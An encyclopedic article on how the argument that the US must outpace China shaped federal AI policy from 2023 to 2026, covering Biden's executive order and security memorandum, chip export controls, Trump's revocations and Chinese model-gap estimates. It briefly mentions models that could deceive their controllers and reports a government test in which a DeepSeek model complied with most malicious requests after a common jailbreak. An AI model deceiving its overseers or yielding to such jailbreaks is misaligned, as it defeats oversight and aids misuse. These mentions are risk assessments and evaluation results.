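# The race-with-China argument in US federal AI policy, 2023–2025

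## The argument and the federal policy it was applied to

The race argument is that the United States must not slow its developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because China would then take the lead. It became a common objection to AI regulation in Washington in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and Congress began to consider rules for AI developers. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both held that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Biden nonetheless ordered the Commerce Department to require safety reports from American developers, and Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The shared goal therefore cannot by itself explain their different policies; the two administrations differed in the further beliefs that turn that goal into a case against safety rules.

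### Four premises

People usually put the argument briefly. "What about China? We can't let China get ahead" is the version in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Race*, a podcast episode on the subject. Getting from there to a conclusion about safety rules takes four premises:

1. A lead in AI brings a large military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough to take that lead.
3. Safety rules slow American developers appreciably.
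4. Neither the benefits of the rules nor an agreement with China would make up for that loss.

The strongest version of the claim about advantage is that AI is a contest with a single winner. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay opposing that view, describes it as the belief that the dominant country will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical power. A weaker version would be enough to support the race argument, but even that depends on what counts as a lead. In September 2023, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distinguished for the Senate intelligence committee between a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity for diffusion, or spreading a technology through the economy. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, found that China, judged by diffusion, was "far from being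 a science and technology superpower". If diffusion determines who leads, a few months' advantage in the best laboratories matters less than the race argument requires.

Whether a rule would put American developers behind China depends on how far ahead they are and how much the rule slows them. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, a six-month delay would cut a 24-month American lead to 18 months, but would turn a four-month lead into a two-month lag. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American work, however, they will also slow down when American developers do.

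Someone could accept all of this and still want safety rules, because the rules may prevent accidents or misuse that would do more harm than the lost time. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would also leave the lead unchanged. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a May 2023 commentary from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, drew a comparison with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and neglected safety measures at an obscure power plant caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War while the world's attention was on the arms race. Supporters of the race argument have to judge that risks of this sort are smaller than the risk of falling behind, or that American rules would do little to reduce them.

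### Slowing China instead

A government can try to widen its lead in AI by speeding up its own developers, through research money, visas for foreign engineers or lighter regulation, or by slowing the other country down. The race argument is only about speeding up domestic developers, but the Biden administration's most forceful measures on AI and China were meant to slow China down.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the reasoning in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had long followed a "sliding scale" in export policy, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory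 chips.

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department put this into effect with new export controls, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a government licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips or to supply goods for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also restricted manufacturing, to keep China from making the chips itself. Applications for licences to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial" if the factories made logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre level or finer, with similar cut-offs for memory. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to help such factories with production. Covington's law firm note *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022)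 connected the rules directly to Sullivan's speech and called them a sweeping change.

The Bureau's officials justified the rules mostly on military grounds. They cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and autonomous military systems, along with surveillance of Chinese citizens, and one official cited Beijing's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The rules also applied to civilian businesses, such as chatbot companies, because they covered sales of advanced chips to any user based in China. The Center for Humane Technology noted this broader coverage when it corrected a guest who had thought the rules applied only to military users.

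Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the Bureau changed the performance test to cover those chips too. The revised rule appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October, according to the trade-compliance service Visual Compliance (2023).

The case for controls of this kind assumes that a lead is valuable and that China might close it. It does not depend on any view about safety rules. If anything, the controls weaken the case against such rules, because American developers could use any time the controls add to Chinese development for testing without reducing their lead. The administration could consistently hold that China must not catch up and that American companies should report on the dangers of their models.

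### What Biden's order required

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, five days after the revised chip rule appeared. Most of the very long order consists of tasks and deadlines for federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classes it as applying primarily to government, not the private sector. The main exception is a short passage in which Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies within 90 days. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

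The duty fell on any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs to make biological weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by deceiving the people meant to control them. Such a company had to tell the government about:

- its training activities and plans, and the security around them;
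- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about those results.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

That definition was too vague to show exactly which models it covered, so Biden set a provisional threshold that Commerce could later change. The reports were due for any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would take a little under four months to reach the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

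These duties were light. No company needed a licence or the government's approval to train or release a model, and no model had to pass a test. Companies also had no clear duty to test their models. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had chosen to run. Five months earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the Senate for much stricter rules: an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke their licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Reporting alone seems unlikely to have delayed a developer by months.

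Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This provision, too, was aimed outside the United States, and it did not bind companies until Commerce had written the regulations.

The order assigned the rest of the safety work to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write voluntary red-teaming guidelines for developers and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST to handle this testing and guidance, although the order does not mention such an institute. The Energy Department was to build tools to detect whether a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. White House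 staff were to draft a separate policy on AI in defence and intelligence, which became Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum.

The word "China" does not appear in the 2023 order. The order refers to "adversaries" and foreign cyber actors, and it comes closest to describing China as a rival when Biden pledges to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Leadership is a constant theme. Biden wrote that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead". To speed up American work, he ordered easier visas for AI specialists, a pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power, and a plan to train 500 new scientists by 2025. He defined leadership to include both technical advances and "pioneering those systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly". Under that definition, a safety rule can be part of leadership,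 which makes the premise that rules and leadership conflict much weaker.

### The argument in Washington in 2023

People were making the race argument well before Biden signed. In March 2023 a group of technologists, including Elon Musk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview, he thought the dangers might be worse than people were saying and wanted the industry to agree on guardrails at once. He objected to stopping, and to a government that he expected to be clumsy.

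Altman used the argument in a similarly limited way. At the 16 May hearing where Altman proposed the licensing agency, Senator Peter Welch asked him what perils such an agency might bring. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman answered first that "you slow down American industry" so that China "or somebody else makes faster progress", and second that rules might burden small companies that could not afford them. In 2023 Altman treated China as a reason to design regulation carefully, and he kept asking for regulation.

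In July, after a classified briefing on AI and national security, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told Fox News that Democrats wanted rules so stringent that they would stifle American innovation and allow "China to take the lead". He called this a "generational mistake" and opposed the framework that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was preparing, regardless of its contents. He also had a reason unrelated to China, which was that Congress did not have "even the barest modicum of understanding" of AI and was more likely to do harm than good.

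That month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, gave a frank account of how the argument worked in private meetings. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his claim that officials who began by wanting to damage the technology companies changed their tone once he brought up China, and would then say that American AI companies needed to succeed. This is one man's recollection on a podcast and is not evidence that any official changed a decision, but it suggests why companies would use the argument whether or not all four premises held.

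The fullest reply of the time came in June. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article in Foreign Affairs, mainly attacked the premise that China was close. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. A celebrated Chinese model, WuDao 2.0, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Chinese laboratories also leaned heavily on foreign work, so that they resembled a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and on foreign hardware: among the Chinese models the three had studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. (Chinese groups could still legally rent the best American chips through cloud providers, a gap in the export controls that the article pointed out.)

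They added that China regulated its own developers more heavily than the United States did. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and draft rules from April would have made developers verify the truth of their training data. One Chinese executive joked that the models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. These rules are good evidence against the idea that only American companies are regulated. They do not show how much a given American rule would cost, which neither Altman nor Cruz had estimated.

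The estimate of the gap has not held up. When Cruz asked Altman in May 2025 how far ahead the United States was, Altman said "not a huge amount of time", as Fortune (2025) reported. By then Altman wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese and trailed the strongest American systems by some months. The premise that China is close is therefore much stronger than it was in 2023. This does not support the premise about rules, because the gap narrowed while the federal government asked American developers for little more than reports.

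Critics took up the argument the day Biden signed his order. Technology companies and free-market groups warned that it might hold the country back in the global AI race, according to The Washington Times (2023). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that voluntary guidelines would become a "back-door regulatory regime". His fear had some basis, because Biden had told agencies to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water. But Thierer used Europe, rather than China, as his warning. "We don't want to become Europe on tech policy," he wrote, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*.

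## Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. His staff had taken a year to write this defence and intelligence policy, which he had commissioned in his 2023 executive order. The memorandum instructs federal agencies and does not bind private companies. In it, Biden made his administration's fullest case for staying ahead in AI and included safety work as one way to do so.

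The published memorandum does not contain the words "China" or "PRC". It refers to "competitors", "adversaries" and "foreign states". A classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI and may be more specific. However, White House officials briefing reporters the day before the memorandum's release warned that slow adoption of AI could expose the United States to a strategic surprise by "rivals, such as China". In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interpret most of the memorandum as a plan to outcompete China.

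### Keeping the lead

In section 1(f), Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act "with responsible speed" to use AI for national security and to make American AI safe and trustworthy. He thus treated neglect of safety as one way the country could lose its lead, whereas people who make the race argument say that safety rules would cause that loss.

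Most of the measures in section 3 were meant to speed up American AI development. Biden wrote that competitors might soon put more into research than American developers could match without government support. He made it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners enter and work in the country, and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to bring in AI and chip specialists. His chief of staff was to coordinate faster permits for data centres and for the power plants and transmission lines they need. National security adviser Jake Sullivan spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" within a few years, when total US generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. As CSIS pointed out, Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and permits, so the White House could do little more than coordinate.

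The memorandum sought to protect the US lead in AI from theft by rivals. Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days to help agencies detect foreign threats to AI and chip companies. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. The memorandum placed particular emphasis on model weights, because anyone who obtained them could reproduce a model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost.

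None of these measures required a developer to slow down. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, welcomed the memorandum as proof that the administration was serious about the threat of losing the AI race in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024).

### Tests for models and limits for agencies

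The safety provisions in section 3.3 placed few requirements on companies. Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers and gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". AISI would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. It would share its findings with the developer and suggest fixes, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release.

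The memorandum directed other agencies to run classified tests. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to test how much models could assist cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department then had to complete its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher who contributed to CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, counted eight tasks due within a year for which the AI Safety Institute was wholly or partly responsible. He thought the institute lacked the money and staff for them.

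The heavier duties, in section 4, applied to the government's own use of AI. Biden called for a separate framework for national security agencies, which the White House published the same day. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), an Arms Control Association article, describes the framework's main categories. Agencies could not use AI for certain purposes, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "High-impact" uses, such as placing people on watchlists or deciding asylum claims, were allowed if the agency assessed the risks, checked the quality of the data, tested the system and kept monitoring it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but nobody could waive the outright prohibitions.

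### Sullivan's claim that safeguards speed adoption

Sullivan presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University in Washington on the day it was signed. Unlike the memorandum, his speech mentioned China repeatedly. He said that China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 per cent a year while American funding for non-defence research had fallen, and that American companies were competing directly with Huawei to supply digital services abroad. His main worry was that a country could have the best models and still lose to a rival that deployed its own sooner. This is close to Ding's distinction between innovation and diffusion, applied to armies and intelligence services.

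He then disputed the premise that safety rules slow a country down. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said. People who doubt that a system is reliable are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. He argued that testing and clear limits would reduce that doubt and let agencies "move faster". As a precedent he cited the early railways, where safety standards had let trains run faster because they brought confidence and compatibility.

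One of the White House officials had similarly said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the rules allow. According to CSIS, this is because staff in a large bureaucracy fear for their careers if they break a regulation they have never heard of, a reason Sullivan had left out. A list of permitted and prohibited uses, it said, relieves that fear.

All this is plausible for a military buyer, but Sullivan gave no figures and named no agency that had adopted AI sooner because of a safeguard. Some obstacles to adoption also had nothing to do with safety. Emelia Probasco, another of the CSET researchers, complained that the armed forces' process for licensing commercial AI services was still too slow. Agencies had struggled for years to reform their hiring and contracting. If these were the main causes of delay, better safeguards would not have helped much.

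Sullivan's argument applies only partly to private developers. Rules that make AI systems more dependable may lead a hospital, like an agency, to buy them sooner. But a company training its next model does not need reassurance to proceed, and a compulsory test before release takes up its time even if the test later helps its customers. Better brakes let a train run faster, as in the railway example, but a report to the Commerce Department does not make a model more capable. Sullivan's claim therefore weakens the case against safety rules much more if the race is about using AI than if it is about having the most capable model.

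The administration itself did not take the claim that far. When a reporter asked whether the companies' voluntary safety commitments should become law, an official replied that work with Congress was continuing and that the memorandum was about commitments by the government.

### Critics at home and in China

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute worried that the safeguards would go too far. In a collection of expert reactions published by Just Security, an online journal of security law, he wrote that China and other competitors "will not respect U.S. limitations or guardrails", so the government should avoid restricting its own efforts and American industry too much. He accepted that some guardrails were necessary and asked for continuous review of the prohibited and high-impact lists. He is probably right about China, but that does not rebut Sullivan's argument that clear rules make American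 agencies quicker. If they do, they are worth having even if China has none.

Civil liberties lawyers had the opposite complaint. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that agencies would keep policing themselves in secret. The framework prohibited using AI to target people "solely" for exercising rights such as free speech, and Toomey and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, thought an agency could avoid this ban by citing an additional reason. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, noted that agencies had to report to the president or his security adviser but not to Congress. These criticisms also weaken Sullivan's case, because safeguards that an agency can waive for itself in secret will do less to create the trust he was relying on.

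Other analysts questioned the emphasis on frontier models. Bill Drexel of CNAS pointed out in Just Security that many of the most important military uses of AI so far had little to do with such models. Sam Bresnick of CSET agreed that the military value of frontier models was largely unproven, and noted that the memorandum did not cover the smaller models that run on drones. If they are right, a lead in frontier models brings less military advantage than is assumed in both the memorandum and the race argument.

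The next day, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024), quoting Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University. Li said that the United States was erecting barriers to protect its dominance while setting rules for other countries to follow. Comments in state media are a weak guide to what Chinese officials privately concluded. According to Macao News (2024), observers cited by the South China Morning Post expected Beijing to push harder for self-reliance in AI. An American effort to stay ahead may therefore speed up China's progress, a risk that the race argument leaves out.

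### Talks with Beijing

In section 5, Biden told the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms on safe AI, including guidance on engaging with competitors. His administration was already talking to China, and the results of those talks are directly relevant to the fourth premise of the race argument.

Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to have government experts from both countries discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once in the following months, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), each side explained its approach to AI safety, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Chinese delegation protested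 against American "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese foreign ministry's account, judged that the meeting produced very limited consensus and no agreement.

The one concrete result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Trump had won the election, when Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had never said this before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xi also attacked the American export controls at the meeting.

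Sullivan made modest claims for the statement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the two countries needed to start somewhere. One reporter said China had refused to sign a similar commitment in Seoul earlier that autumn, and asked what had changed. Sullivan answered only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier. He had no assurance that Trump would keep to it.

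The statement included no way to verify compliance and did not require either country to slow AI development. It is evidence that the two governments could agree on a narrow military danger while the chip controls were in force, but it does not show whether they could have agreed to restrain frontier model development. A supporter of the race argument could fairly say that a year of diplomacy had produced nothing the United States could rely on instead of a lead over China.

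### The AI Diffusion Rule

In his October speech, Sullivan also previewed a policy on how AI should spread to the rest of the world. He said that China was building digital infrastructure for other countries, and that a country that accepted it would find it expensive to change course later. Sullivan wanted the United States to offer a more attractive alternative, while controlling exports of the most advanced chips and setting security standards for partnerships.

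The Commerce Department published the resulting AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, faced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Companies that met security standards could obtain more, as could governments that signed agreements with Washington.

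The Department also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the 2023 order. It did not require licences for open-weight models.

With the middle tier, the administration extended its chip controls well beyond China. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips, or renting access to them, through third countries, and to use the demand for American chips to make foreign data centres adopt American security standards. But countries facing a limit might turn to Chinese suppliers, which was the outcome Sullivan had wanted to prevent. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

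### Trump's replacement

Shortly before the 2024 election, Castro predicted in Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) that a Trump administration "would just pull the plug" on the memorandum. CSIS thought Trump might cancel only parts of it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office but did not formally rescind the memorandum until 5 June 2026, when he signed its successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

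Trump wrote that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. Like Biden, he did not name China. He also blamed his predecessors for a dangerous dependence on single suppliers, and the White House complained about "ideological mandates" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Neither complaint concerned a foreign rival. Trump took the opposite view to Sullivan's on the effect of safeguards, and offered no more evidence than Sullivan had.

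Trump still kept much of the substance of Biden's memorandum. His own memo required agencies to ensure that their AI systems are reliable and controllable, and gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses on what the memo requires rather than its rhetoric. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought that Trump was treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements, which is close to Sullivan's position.

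Commentators disagreed about whether the new memorandum made US policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a decisive shift from governance first to speed first, and the privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) to the loss of safeguards. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious stance. They disagreed partly because Klare compared the new memorandum with Trump's earlier policy, while Small Wars Journal compared it with Biden's.

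The clearest differences are that Trump's published text omits Biden's measures on skilled immigration and programme for international norms, and does not assign a civilian institute to test frontier models before release. Instead, agencies test the systems they use. Trump also demanded that no supplier be able to disable or materially alter a system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval, and told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy. Nguyen traced these terms to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and turning to other vendors.

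## The revocation of Biden's order and Vance's Paris speech, January–February 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI as part of a general order that cancelled 78 of Biden's measures. Three days later he signed a separate order on AI, in which he set a new policy and told officials to look for anything left over from the old one. Accounts often merge the two orders, partly because Trump wrote that the second "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

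### Two orders in four days

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the first order, which revoked Biden's AI order, and a letter in which Trump confirmed the revocation to the Speaker of the House. Biden's AI order is 59th on the list of rescissions, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump justified the list as a whole, blaming diversity programmes for corrupting institutions, open borders for endangering Americans, and "climate extremism" for inflation and excessive regulation. The document mentions AI only in the list and does not mention China.

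The second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register. Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so, which became the Action Plan of July 2025. The advisers also had to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

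Trump did not mention foreign countries, adversaries or competitors in this order either. The only fault he named in AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Fortune (2025) pointed out that he did not identify which existing policies were hindering AI.

"Dominance" implies a rival, and China was the obvious one, so readers could reasonably assume a race. Trump also assumed two premises of the race argument, that a lead is valuable and that government policies were holding American developers back. But he did not claim that China was close behind or weigh the benefits of Biden's rules against their drawbacks.

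### The promise to repeal

Trump began promising to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally late that year, he promised both to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, Defense One (2024) reported.

The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its election platform the following July. It called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In his January 2025 order, Trump repeated the phrase "human flourishing" and the platform's objection to ideological bias.

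That complaint referred to actual policies. Biden had asked agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, and one result was a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. A person could oppose such a rule without having any view about China.

In the platform, Republicans also promised to revoke China's favourable trade status, phase out imports of essential goods from China, stop it from buying American land and industries, and keep its cars out of the American market. None of these promises mentions AI. The promise to repeal Biden's order is in the chapter on the economy, between passages on cryptocurrency and space.

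Some of the order's opponents did make the race argument. The Washington Examiner reported in 2024 that critics thought the order put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer objected instead that Biden had spoiled the chances of a bipartisan law by acting alone through a "massive 110-page executive order". The party's platform used neither argument and objected to the order on grounds of innovation and ideology.

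### What ended, and whether the order had slowed anyone

Much of the work Biden had ordered was finished by January 2025, and revoking his order did not undo it. By July 2024 the White House had issued guidance on agencies' use of AI in high-risk settings such as government benefits. Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise that guidance and a companion memorandum on buying AI. The office issued replacements in April 2025 that still required agencies to test and assess their highest-stakes uses of AI.

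The AI Safety Institute, which the order had not mentioned, also remained in place. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Biden's 2024 national security memorandum stayed in force too, although Trump had given his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to cancel.

The clearest loss was the requirement that companies report on their largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make those reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, and the revocation removed the main reason to do so.

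Trump gave no example in either order of a company that had delayed or abandoned a model because of Biden's rules. American companies released several frontier models during the fifteen months Biden's order was in force, including OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The required reports may have delayed some releases, but not enough to stop rapid progress. In Paris three weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its investment and its leading position in AI. If he was right, Biden's order cannot have been much of an obstacle.

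The order's opponents had a better case about its future effects. Thierer had feared that voluntary guidelines would become binding rules, and revoking the order made that less likely. But nobody had written those rules yet, so their cost could only be guessed at, and neither Trump nor the party offered an estimate.

### DeepSeek's R1

On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 did about as well on several tests as OpenAI's o1, first released in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported a surprisingly low training cost for the model it built R1 on.

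A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent as investors began to doubt that AI would need ever more chips. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. That evening Trump told House Republicans in Florida that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

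R1 therefore could not have caused the promise to repeal, which was more than a year old, and it is very unlikely to have affected the revocation, which happened the day R1 was released. The January 2025 order also came before the market fall and Trump's remark. R1 made the race argument more persuasive afterwards, because it was much harder to claim that Chinese developers were years behind.

DeepSeek's R1 model gave less support to the claim that safety rules decide who leads. China already regulated its chatbot developers more heavily than the United States did, yet DeepSeek had nearly caught up with American developers. People could also cite R1 in support of quite different policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that it made export controls on chips more important.

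### How far behind Chinese models were

R1's four-month lag was unusually short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags of four to 14 months. Epoch combined results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score.

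The government made its own comparison in September 2025, when CAISI tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". If he was right, the United States had more room for safety rules than the race argument assumes.

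The same tests found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The administration was using safety to promote American models, which fits Sullivan's claim that trustworthy systems spread faster. It fits less well with the idea that safety work makes a country lose the race.

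By spring 2026, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). It used a method borrowed from the marking of school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It inferred each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

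V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times higher. V4 Pro's closest American equivalent was GPT-5, then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro lagged by only about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. In three mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a private software test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, even unintentionally, and CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing any results. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to general ability, although CAISI works for a department with an interest in an American lead.

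The gap then narrowed further. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched an American model only four months older.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of website-coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in cybersecurity, government testers at the UK AISI and the US CAISI found that K3 performed "significantly below" the best recent models, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi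 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported.

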